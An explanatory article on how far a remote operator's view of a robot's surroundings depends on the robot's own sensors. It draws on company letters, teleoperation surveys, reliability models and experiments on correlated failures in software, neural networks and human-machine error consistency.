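# Common-cause dependence between robot perception and the remote operator's view

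## What does a remote operator see, and what does independence mean?

A remote operator is a person who advises a robot, approves its plans or drives it from a distance. "Robot" here means any machine that moves by its own software in the physical world, including driverless taxis and trucks, sidewalk delivery carts and humanoids that fold laundry. Developers employ remote operators because the software still meets situations it cannot resolve alone, such as an unusual road closure. The truck company Aurora has operators in Texas and Pennsylvania and uses them much as a haulage firm uses dispatchers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company replies to questions from US senator Edward Markey. How well an operator can catch what a robot overlooks depends on where the operator's view comes from, and in the deployments that companies have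 described, it comes almost entirely from the robot.

The robotaxi company Motional described a typical case in its letter to Markey. A car enters a pickup area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends the remote center in Las Vegas a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator, who has access to the car's exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row into the outer lane to get around the blockage. Suppose, as an invented addition to this case, that somebody has hung a thin gray chain across that outer lane. At dusk the cameras barely register it, and the detection software reports open road. The operator, looking at a picture from the same cameras, also sees open road and sends the car forward, so the human check adds no protection against the error.

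### From the scene to the reply

Information about the chain can be lost at several points between the street and the operator's answer. Some losses affect both the software and the operator, while others affect only one.

| Stage | Robot's side | Operator's side | Same path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Light, sound and echoes from the street | The same | Yes |
| Sensor | Cameras, often with radar, lidar (laser ranging) or ultrasound | Usually the cameras, sometimes more | Yes, for every sensor whose data the operator receives |
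| Onboard processing | Software turns readings into a list of objects and a map of free space | Software prepares a feed, sometimes with those objects drawn in | Partly |
| Compression and transmission | Not needed | An encoder shrinks the video and a mobile network carries it | No |
| Display | Not needed | Video, a 3D reconstruction, or both | No, apart from any objects drawn in |
| Judgment | Planning software picks a maneuver | A person decides what the picture means | No |
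| Reply | Software weighs the advice against current sensor data | The person sends an approval, a path or a command | The paths meet again |

The robot's perception software and the remote operator share everything up to the sensor's output. If the chain is too thin for the camera to resolve, or mud on the lens hides it, the image does not contain it, and neither better software nor a more attentive operator can find it there.

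After the sensor, the data take two paths. On board, the perception system (the sensors plus the software that estimates what is around the robot) reduces the readings to objects and free space. The operator's copy goes out over a phone network, where compression can smear thin objects and the picture is delayed. These losses affect only the operator. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that the delay from vehicle to operator is generally 100 to 140 milliseconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. So the operator normally works from a slightly older and coarser image than the software had. Any value the operator has as a check on a shared image comes from interpreting it differently than the software does. Someone who knows what chains across driveways look like may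 recognize one from a few gray pixels that a detector discarded.

The operator's view is only partly independent of the robot's perception, because some of the robot's conclusions appear on the operator's screen. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a workstation with live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, a rewind function, and a 3D graphical scene of what the car perceives. The operator can interpret the camera feeds directly, but the 3D scene shows the software's interpretation, so if the software has not detected the chain, the scene shows an empty lane. Companies often stress that the software checks the operator's advice, but it does so with the same perception system that missed the chain.

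### Advising and driving

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard's definitions. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information" when the automated system meets something it cannot manage. The software keeps control of the vehicle's motion, and the human need not answer in real time. In remote driving, the human performs part or all of the driving in real time. The standard also defines the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a robot should reach if it cannot go on, to reduce the risk of a crash.

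Bogdoll and colleagues noticed that these definitions overlap awkwardly. Classifying an object is an example of what a remote assistant might do, but detecting and responding to objects is part of the driving task, which the software must perform itself. An assistant who says "that is a chain" is therefore close to the boundary between assisting and driving, but this is the kind of correction one would want from a person there to catch perception errors.

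The distinction between advising and driving describes who moves the machine, not who perceives for it. In *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) sorted the designs by which parts of the robot's sense-plan-act sequence the operator takes over. At one end is direct control, in which the operator drives with a steering wheel and pedals. In trajectory guidance, the operator does the perceiving and all the planning, and the vehicle only tracks the path and speed it receives. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a camera image or map, and the vehicle plans its own motion along them around any obstacles it has detected. In interactive path planning, the software computes several candidate paths from a grid map and the operator picks one. The less the operator does, the more the design depends on the robot's perception.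 If a chain is missing from the grid map, the software will not rule out paths that cross it, so every path offered to the operator may look clear. A remote driver does not rely on the grid map but still sees the road through the robot's cameras.

Most of the companies that answered Markey offer only assistance. The exception is Tesla, whose policy director wrote that operators may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's operators have a tool to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a fast lane, though the company said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Koopman disputes the industry's labels in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense," if not full teleoperators.

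### What companies say the operator sees

Markey asked the companies about operators' duties, locations, licenses, drug tests, response times and cybersecurity. He did not ask what the operator sees, so the letters mention it only in passing.

The most direct statement comes from the robotaxi company Zoox, whose general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote that its tool lets staff "see what the ADS sees, hears, and actions it intends to take" (ADS stands for automated driving system). This design is sensible for working out why a car has stopped, but it gives the operator largely the same view as the car. Motional gives its operators access to the exterior sensors and cameras but not to the cabin's cameras and microphones. May Mobility says it streams raw data to the operator and does not keep it after the session. Aurora and Nuro did not describe the display.

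People are the only sources outside the vehicle's sensors that the letters mention. Tesla's operators can talk with a rider who has asked for help, a special team at Waymo speaks with riders and police after a collision, and Motional can send staff to the vehicle if nobody can resolve the problem remotely. A rider's view through the window is a second view, meaning information about the scene that reaches the operator by a path the robot's perception system does not use. No letter describes a street camera, a drone or another vehicle as a source of one.

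Remote operators of delivery robots may have less information than the robots do. Starship lists twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors (which measure distance by timing reflected light) on its sidewalk robots, and says a remote assistant monitors them constantly. Michigan Public (2017) described the assistant's job as looking through the cameras and working out the best action. Serve Robotics also fits its sidewalk robots with lidar and ultrasonic sensors, while its chief executive speaks of a "remote video feed" for the human. If operators get only video, the robots have ways to detect an obstacle that the operators lack.

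The household humanoid NEO, made by 1X, has fewer sensors for the robot and operator to share. 1X's *NEO* page lists one pair of fisheye cameras and four microphones, and offers owners a company "Expert" who can "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times" for chores the robot does not know. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), presents this as a way for the robot to learn while the chore gets done. Fortune (2026) reported that the expert wears a virtual-reality headset and works through the robot's body and cameras, and that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously in one journalist's test. The operator can also see less than the cameras record, because the system can blur people for privacy, The Jerusalem Post reported. Blurring is reasonable in a bedroom, but it deprives the operator of information about the people a moving robot has to avoid.

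### Common causes and independent layers

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or condition defeats two or more safeguards. Safe Autonomy's *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022), an excerpt from Koopman's book on autonomous vehicle safety, gives the example of a developer who contracts with two mobile providers so that the operator's connection survives the loss of either. The two providers may have antennas on the same tower or run their traffic through the same bundle of fiber, so a single fire or excavation accident could cut off both. Similarly, mud on a camera that feeds both the detection software and the operator's screen can impair both at once.

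A safety layer is independent if its chance of failing does not rise when the safeguard or system it backs up has failed. This condition is stricter than physical separation. A person in Las Vegas and a computer in a car share no parts, yet both miss the chain. High accuracy does not guarantee independence either. An operator might answer nearly every request correctly, because nearly every request concerns something the cameras show well, and still be useless in the few cases where the robot has missed a hazard, which are the cases a backup exists for.

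The companies differ in how much they claim for remote assistance. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes consulting a human even when the car could confidently proceed as "a helpful safety redundancy." Nuro writes of "multiple independent layers of protection" and counts the monitoring and auditing of remote assistance among its measures. Motional claims less, saying that it uses remote assistance in a support role and not as a failsafe, so a shared camera undermines its claim the least of the three.

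### Sensing, interpretation and the decision to look

An operator can depend on the robot in three separate ways, and a design that cures one may leave the others as they were.

Sensing is independent when the operator has a second view, such as one from a lamp-post camera that covers the lane with the chain. Mud on the car's lens would not obscure that view. But suppose everything after the sensing is shared, so that the developer runs the lamp-post video through the same detection software the car uses and shows the operator only the objects it finds, and only when the car sends a request. If that software does not recognize thin chains, the lane will look empty from the lamp post too.

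Independence of interpretation means that the operator works out what is in the scene without relying on the robot's conclusions. Perception modification, which Feiler and Diermeyer proposed and Majstorović and colleagues describe, comes close. It is used when a robot has stopped for an obstacle that is not there or does not matter, such as a plastic bag. The operator sees the robot's object list and grid map with the video laid over them, judges that the robot is wrong, and draws a polygon around the area, which the robot then treats as free space. The operator overrules the robot's interpretation, but uses the robot's own sensor data and can do so only because the robot has already stopped. The technique therefore suits false alarms but not missed hazards, since a hazard that the robot fails to detect does not make the robot stop and so gives the operator no chance to step in.

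The decision to look is independent when something other than the robot's own doubt brings the operator to the screen. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said in remarks published by Alliance of CEOs that the company's robots turn remote video off in areas where they are cleared to run alone, but turn it on while crossing intersections. The robot's location triggers the video, whether or not the software has noticed anything unusual. NEO's scheduled sessions are triggered by time instead. Neither arrangement gives the operator a second view of the scene. If Serve sent a map of detected objects instead of video, the operator would have no independence of interpretation either, and would see only the software's interpretation, though still at independently chosen times.

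Robotaxi companies mostly rely on the car to determine when a remote operator looks. Waymo's operators answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at a time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Zoox says that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Safe Autonomy calls reliance on such requests a circular dependency. Machine-learning systems are prone to false confidence, so the hardest thing for the vehicle to get right is recognizing that it is in trouble, and a plan that relies on it to call for help assumes that it can do this. Waymo partly addresses the problem, since its cars also send requests about ambiguous situations that they could handle alone, which covers more cases than a rule based on failure would. But the software still has to register the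 situation as ambiguous, and if its detector misses the chain, it will treat the outer lane as an ordinary empty lane.

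## How much protection is lost when robot and operator fail together?

Most remote operators presumably fall somewhere between one who misses everything the robot misses and one whose mistakes have nothing to do with the robot's. Where they fall depends on the last term of a standard identity:

P(both miss) = P(robot misses) × P(operator misses, given that the robot missed)

The conditional miss rate is the share of the robot's missed hazards that the operator also misses. If it is 1 in 20, the operator catches 19 of every 20 hazards the robot misses. A safeguard's risk reduction factor is the number by which it divides the rate of dangerous outcomes, so the operator's factor is 20.

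The operator's average error rate is the wrong number to use, even though it is easier to measure, because it mostly reflects scenes that the robot handles correctly. Whatever made the robot miss a hazard, such as glare, may also affect the operator.

A correct answer that comes too late must also count as a miss. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, modeled a car that sometimes overlooks hazards such as a braking vehicle ahead. Some of these hazards resolve themselves, for instance when the vehicle ahead speeds up again, so not every miss leads to a crash. But on open road at more than 15 meters per second, a hazard in the model stays overlooked for only 0.8 seconds on average before the car either notices it late or crashes. An operator working from delayed video can do almost nothing in that time, however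 good the picture. The calculations below therefore apply best to slower decisions, such as whether a stopped car should move off.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet of robots meets a million hazards and misses 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 of them. An operator with a good view misses 1 in 20. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the operator misses 50 of those 1,000 hazards. Robots and operator together then miss 5 in every 100,000 hazards, so the operator provides a risk reduction factor of 20.

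Now suppose that 20% of the robot's misses have a cause that also hides the hazard completely from the operator, such as mud on the only camera that faces it. This fraction is called the shared-cause share. The operator misses all 200 of these hazards and 1 in 20 of the other 800, or 40 more. The robot and operator both miss 240 hazards, or 24 in 100,000. The conditional miss rate is 24% and the risk reduction factor is about 4.2.

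Protection has fallen by almost four fifths, but the operator's overall miss rate has barely changed. Over the million hazards, the operator now misses 50,190 instead of 50,000, or 5.02% instead of 5%. A test on ordinary scenes would need a very large sample to detect that difference.

If *s* is the share of robot failures with a shared cause and *m* is the operator's miss rate with a good view, the operator's conditional miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. The table varies *s* and keeps the other invented numbers fixed.

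| Shared-cause share | Conditional miss rate | Both miss, per 100,000 hazards | Risk reduction factor | Factor if the operator never errs with a good view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 5% | 9.8% | 9.8 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 14.5 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 24% | 24 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives the upper limit, 1/*s*, which operator skill cannot raise. With a share of 20%, training operators until they miss only 1 in 100 clearly visible hazards raises the factor from 4.2 to 4.8. Halving the share instead raises it to 6.9 with the same operators, so a second view can add more protection than better training.

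In practice, a shared cause may not blind the operator completely. Glare that defeats a detector may still leave a person a 50% chance of recognizing a cyclist. If the operator had that chance in the shared 20% of cases, the conditional miss rate would be 14% and the factor about 7. However, the example assumes that the operator looks at every hazard, and a robot that has detected nothing may never ask the operator to look.

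### Correlation and the beta factor

Engineers often describe dependence with a correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For two channels with the same failure rate *p*,

P(both) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both channels fail if their failures are independent. With *p* = 0.001, it is 1 in a million. If ρ is 0.1, the second term adds almost 100 in a million, making joint failure about 100 times as frequent as it would be under independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, used an approximation of this formula to ask whether redundant perception could make self-driving cars easier to test. Once ρ is much larger than *p*, the second channel reduces the failure rate by a factor of only about 1/ρ, however reliable each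 channel is by itself. Even a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues call extremely weak, limits the reduction to a factor of about 100.

A person and a robot do not have equal failure rates, and for them the coefficient can mislead. If the rates are *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

P(both) = *pq* + ρ√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

In the worked example, where a shared cause removed almost four fifths of the protection, ρ is about 0.03. Even if the operator missed every hazard the robot missed, ρ would be only about 0.14, because most of the operator's misses would still involve hazards the robot had seen. So when one party errs fifty times as often as the other, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that the protection is intact, whereas the conditional miss rate still shows the loss.

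The beta-factor model, a standard tool for redundant hardware such as pumps and valves, splits each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and the rest occur independently. For two components,

P(both) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this again gives about 1 in 10,000. The model suits two pumps of the same make because they have the same failure rate and wear out in the same ways, and because a shared event such as a flood usually disables both. Besides the failure rate, it needs only β, which engineers can estimate from records of similar equipment.

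The robot and the operator fail at different rates, so β has no single failure rate to split. In the worked example, the 200 shared failures are 20% of the robot's misses but only 0.4% of the operator's, so β would be 0.2 or 0.004 depending on whose failures one counts. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables everything it affects, but a person with a degraded picture may still work out what is there. A developer can use the idea of a shared fraction, as the worked example does with the robot's misses, but has little reason to use a value of β taken from hardware.

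### Scenes that are hard for everyone

Two observers that share no equipment can still fail together, because some scenes are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed this effect in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting rule takes the majority's output.

Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers, all writing to the same specification. For each possible input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero. Pick one program at random, and its chance of failure is the average of θ over all the inputs it will meet in use. Now pick two. On any given input their chances multiply, because the programmers worked separately, so the chance that both fail there is θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs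 gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so joint failure is always at least as frequent as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input that arises is equally hard.

In a hypothetical case, two observers share no camera and never communicate, and each misses 1 hazard in 1,000. All their misses fall within the same 1% of hazards, perhaps dark objects at dusk, where each misses 1 in 10. If their misses within that group are independent, both miss 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of all hazards, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their misses were independent across all hazards. Giving the operator a private camera would therefore not guarantee independence if that camera also performed poorly at dusk.

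Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, since the chance of a shared error probably varies from input to input. Their own model has a limit too, in that it draws both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller removed that limit in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which allows the versions to come from different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

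P(both fail) = (average of θ₁ × average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

This model fits a robot and its operator more closely. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines diversity for a person working with a machine, using mammography as a case study. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same equation to a maker of software and its checker. It also adds a ratio, which is the rate at which the checker misses the maker's own flaws divided by the rate at which it misses flaws that somebody planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the worked example, the checker misses 24% of the maker's flaws and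 5% of the planted ones, so the ratio is 4.8.

Ghanem expects a human reviewer and a machine to share fewer hard cases than two machines do, because the human and the machine learned in different ways from different data. But Ghanem treats this as something to measure for each pair, and warns that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view loses some independence.

### What happened when people tested for independence

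The models do not show how large the effect is in practice. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It used 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, because using the same set for all of them could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a trusted reference program.

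Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

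The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one classroom. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an unclear specification. Programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

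Supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper was fairly careful not to overgeneralize. It covered one small application and concluded that redundancy may improve reliability less than a calculation assuming independence predicts, not that redundancy is useless.

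Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Using different agents did not reliably help. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents for which a correlation exists, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

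Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The gain seems to come largely from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Two sound partners can outvote it. Voting removed isolated errors but left shared ones almost unchanged. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, and at the 95th percentile voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

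*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira et al., 2026) proposes expressing such results as the reliability that voting added divided by the amount it would have added if failures were independent. By Ghanem's account, Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems, and five-way votes across models achieved less than half of the gain expected under independence.

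### Redundant networks and shared evidence

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues studied a task closer to street-camera perception than processing radar coordinates. They trained pairs of neural networks to classify small images and recorded when both were wrong. For handwritten letters, the errors of two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Using different network designs or starting weights made no real difference. Training the two on entirely separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58. For small color photographs of animals and machines, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same training images and 0.65 with separate ones.

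These correlations look worse when expressed as conditional miss rates. By the formula above, the second letter network misclassifies about 74% of the images that the first one gets wrong, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. With separate training images, the figure is still about 62%.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how certain the two networks were. Errors in the most confident eighth had a correlation of 0.99 or more, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the least confident eighth. In these tests, a second network was therefore least useful for correcting confident mistakes, which a robot is also least likely to request help with.

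Gottschalk and colleagues then tried two remedies. Penalizing the networks during training for making the same mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3, but only by cutting average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view worked better. Each of five networks saw a flat projection of rotated three-dimensional digits from its own angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. These networks were wrong about a quarter of the time, so at that correlation, when one network is wrong, another is also wrong roughly 43% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors were independent.

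These were toy problems with error rates far above anything acceptable in a vehicle, and rotated digits are a poor stand-in for a camera paired with lidar, so the numbers should not be used in calculations about robotaxis. The ordering does carry over. New data helped more than a new design, and a different view of the object gave the lowest correlation, though on a different set of images. The newer measurements mostly concern language models and the code they write. Ghanem reports one in which Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If perception networks follow the same pattern, which would need testing, a better detector would not necessarily be a better one to pair with another detector.

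He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, separate the observer from the evidence more clearly, though only in simulation. Three simulated AI reviewers vote on whether to allow a risky change to a computer system, such as deleting a database copy, and the change is allowed if at least two approve. In the relevant runs, the change is unsafe and one source of evidence is corrupted.

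| Arrangement | Unsafe approvals, two of three votes needed | Unsafe approvals, all three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Adding more reviewers who saw the same evidence did not help either. With three, five or seven of them, the majority approved the unsafe change in more than 99% of runs. Reviewers with separate evidence also disagreed in about 91% of cases, compared with 26% when evidence was shared, and disagreement is a visible sign that something is wrong upstream. For remote operation, a second operator watching the same muddy camera resembles the second row, and adding a lamp-post camera resembles the third.

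He and Yu say that these runs check whether their program reproduces the mechanism they built into it. They set in advance the chance that corrupted evidence misleads a reviewer, at 94% for one type of fault, which made the shared-evidence vote nearly certain to fail. The different models differed only in label, and the comparison left out faults common to a whole model family. Including those faults would have made the third row look worse. A simulation of this kind can confirm the arithmetic and show how strongly the outcome depends on the voting rule and on who shares which source, but it cannot measure how often a real reviewer, human or artificial, would believe a false picture. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to measure that in language models but have not reported results.

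## Which perception failures mislead both the robot and the operator?

How much protection an operator adds depends heavily on the share of perception failures that mislead both the robot and the operator. One test for whether a failure belongs in that share is whether the operator's picture still shows the hazard. An operator can often correct software that has labeled a pedestrian in plain view as a signpost, but has no evidence for a correction if the pedestrian is behind a van or the camera recorded only white glare where he stands.

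| Failure | Example | Is the hazard in the operator's picture? | Whom it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or blind zone | Child behind a parked van | No | Both |
| Glare, darkness, fog, dirt | Cyclist in front of a low sun | No in severe cases, faintly in mild ones | Both, though not always equally |
| Frozen or delayed camera | Empty lane from three seconds ago | Not if the hazard arrived since | Both |
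| Misaligned sensors | Lidar points shifted against the camera image | Yes | Mainly the robot |
| Compression loss | Thin chain smeared into the road | Faintly or not at all | Operator only |
| Misreading of a clear image | Pedestrian labeled as a signpost | Yes | Robot only, if the operator sees the video itself |

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They also released 94 software routines that add such faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. A developer could use such routines to damage a recording, show it to both a detector and a person, and count the hazards that both miss.

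### Hazards that never reach the picture

Occlusion can mislead both the robot and the operator even when the equipment is working properly. The operator sees from the position of the robot's camera, so neither can see what is behind a parked van. Blind zones, such as a strip close to the bumper that no camera covers, have the same effect. The operator may still infer a hidden hazard, but only if the video contains a clue. For example, a person who sees a ball roll out between two cars expects a child to follow, and an operator who can rewind the video may find that a child walked behind the van ten seconds earlier.

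Light, weather and dirt gradually remove information from the camera image. When the sun shines into a lens, the affected pixels reach their maximum value, so a cyclist looks the same as the sky behind. In darkness, the sensor collects so little light that random noise hides faint shapes. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast, especially for distant objects, while mud blocks or blurs one patch of the image. All of this happens at or before the sensor, so the robot and the operator both lose the same information.

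A frozen camera can be more deceptive than a dark one because its picture still looks normal. Anyone who steps into the lane after the freeze is missing from both the robot's input and the operator's view, and unless something flags the image as stale, neither the software nor the operator has an obvious sign that it is out of date. If only the video encoder freezes, the robot still gets current data and only the operator is misled.

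Sensor misalignment usually leaves the hazard visible in the operator's video. Vibration or heat can shift a sensor slightly, so that the camera image and lidar scan no longer line up and the software places a parked car half a meter from its true position. The plain video doesn't contain this fusion error, so an operator watching it can still judge where the car is. But if the operator steers by clicking points on the video, the robot has to convert each click into a position on the road, and a badly calibrated camera will put the path in the wrong place even if the operator judged the scene correctly.

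Compression loss becomes dangerous when the operator can overrule the robot. For example, the robot may correctly stop for a chain that compression has blurred out of the operator's video. The operator sees an open lane, assumes the stop is a false alarm and clears the robot to proceed. An attacker who tampers with a feed that both the robot and the operator use can cause any of the shared failures and choose when they happen.

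### Clear pictures that the software misreads

A remote operator helps most when the data are good but the robot misinterprets them. Pedestrian detectors make many such mistakes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding any one of a pedestrian's joints significantly raised the detectors' miss rate, and that they performed worst when the lower body was hidden, as when someone stands behind a parked car with only head and shoulders showing. The detectors also missed more pedestrians who stood with their legs together, as people do while waiting to cross, or were side-on to the camera. Most people would recognize all of these pedestrians, given a sharp image and a moment to look.

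The operator can correct such errors only if they can see the image itself, not just the robot's list of objects. They also have to notice the error, which can be hard. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites evidence that people use their own perception as a guide to what an AI system can see. An operator who sees a pedestrian clearly may therefore assume that the robot does too, and not correct it.

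### When some evidence remains

Night driving produces many scenes in which a hazard is only faintly visible. In an example from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector working at night found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. Detection was also less stable at night than in fog or rain. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians, reports a manual check of 300 frames in which the detector missed more people in the dark but still raised few false alarms. Missed people are the worse error for remote operation, because the robot does not stop for them as it would for a false alarm.

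A degraded image can still contain usable information. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in only 3 of 40 attempts with blurred camera images and in none of 40 in low light. When software repaired the images before they reached the control network, the arm succeeded in 35 of 40 and 33 of 40 attempts, respectively. The degraded images evidently held enough information for the task, but the control network could not use it. Repair software also relies on what such scenes normally look like, which helps with a familiar cup but might smooth away an unfamiliar hazard.

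A human operator can use context, motion and time to interpret an unclear image. A few gray pixels mean little in one frame, but if they cross the road at the speed of a bicycle over two seconds, they may suggest a cyclist. A small moving shape is more likely to be a child if the road runs past a school. If the robot is stationary, the operator can wait for a cloud to cover the sun or for spray from a truck to settle. Tracking software also uses motion, so the operator's advantage is a matter of degree, and it disappears if the robot needs an answer within a second.

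The robot may also be able to detect when its image is poor. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested this with fog of different densities. Light fog was hard to detect, but it did little harm to the performance of the networks that label each part of the image. Detection improved as the fog did more harm to their performance. This is fairly reassuring about fog, but the crashes of camera-based Teslas described below suggest that it does not carry over to glare.

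### Do people and networks err on the same images?

Researchers have measured the overlap on deliberately distorted photographs, usually with error consistency, written κ (kappa). It is 1 if two observers are wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they coincide less often. For two observers with equal error rates, κ equals the correlation coefficient ρ.

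Much of this work goes back to a 2021 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people and 52 networks sorted corrupted photographs into 16 categories. The experiment used 17 kinds of corruption, and typically only four to six people were tested on each. People's errors were more like other people's than like the networks'.

Networks have since caught up in accuracy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested people and 58 networks on images with six artificial distortions that networks were unlikely to have met in training, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. In a darkened laboratory, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in total. Each trial showed an image for 2.5 seconds and then gave the person 2 seconds to pick one of 16 categories. The best networks roughly matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly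 beat them on the other three. Even so, the networks' mistakes had not become much more like people's, and κ between people and networks ranged only from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models.

If an operator and a network each get 20% of images wrong and their errors are independent (κ = 0), the operator will also get 20% of the network's failures wrong. At κ = 0.4, the top of the measured range, that share rises to 52%. The operator would then correct 48% of the network's errors, compared with 80% if the errors were independent.

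*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) details the measure's weaknesses. When two observers differ in accuracy, κ cannot reach 1 however similar they are otherwise, so a low value may partly reflect a gap in skill. κ is also noisy. Even with 400 images, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. When Klein and colleagues reanalyzed those data, the general gap remained, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant. A developer can reasonably expect human and machine errors to overlap partially, but should not use these scores to choose the detector that best complements a human.

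Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the same 2021 images by how hard people found them. Across the difficulty levels at which people could still recognize anything, one person's mistakes predicted another person's answers better than any network's. A second remote operator watching the same feed is therefore likely to repeat many of the first one's errors. Among the networks, vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, made the most consistently humanlike errors. Many robot makers now build on such models, so their robots may come to share more mistakes with their operators, though confirming this would require measurements on robots.

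In the most distorted images, people did no better than guessing, and their errors no longer coincided more often than chance would predict. This independence doesn't make one observer a useful check on the other. Two observers who guess among 16 categories have a κ of 0, but each is wrong about 94% of the time and both are wrong about 88% of the time.

In all of these tests, people name the main object in a still photograph shown for a few seconds at most. An operator watches moving video, may have longer to look, and has to notice a hazard that nobody has pointed out. The experiments therefore support the view that people and networks fail differently on degraded images, but they don't provide a number to use in a safety calculation.

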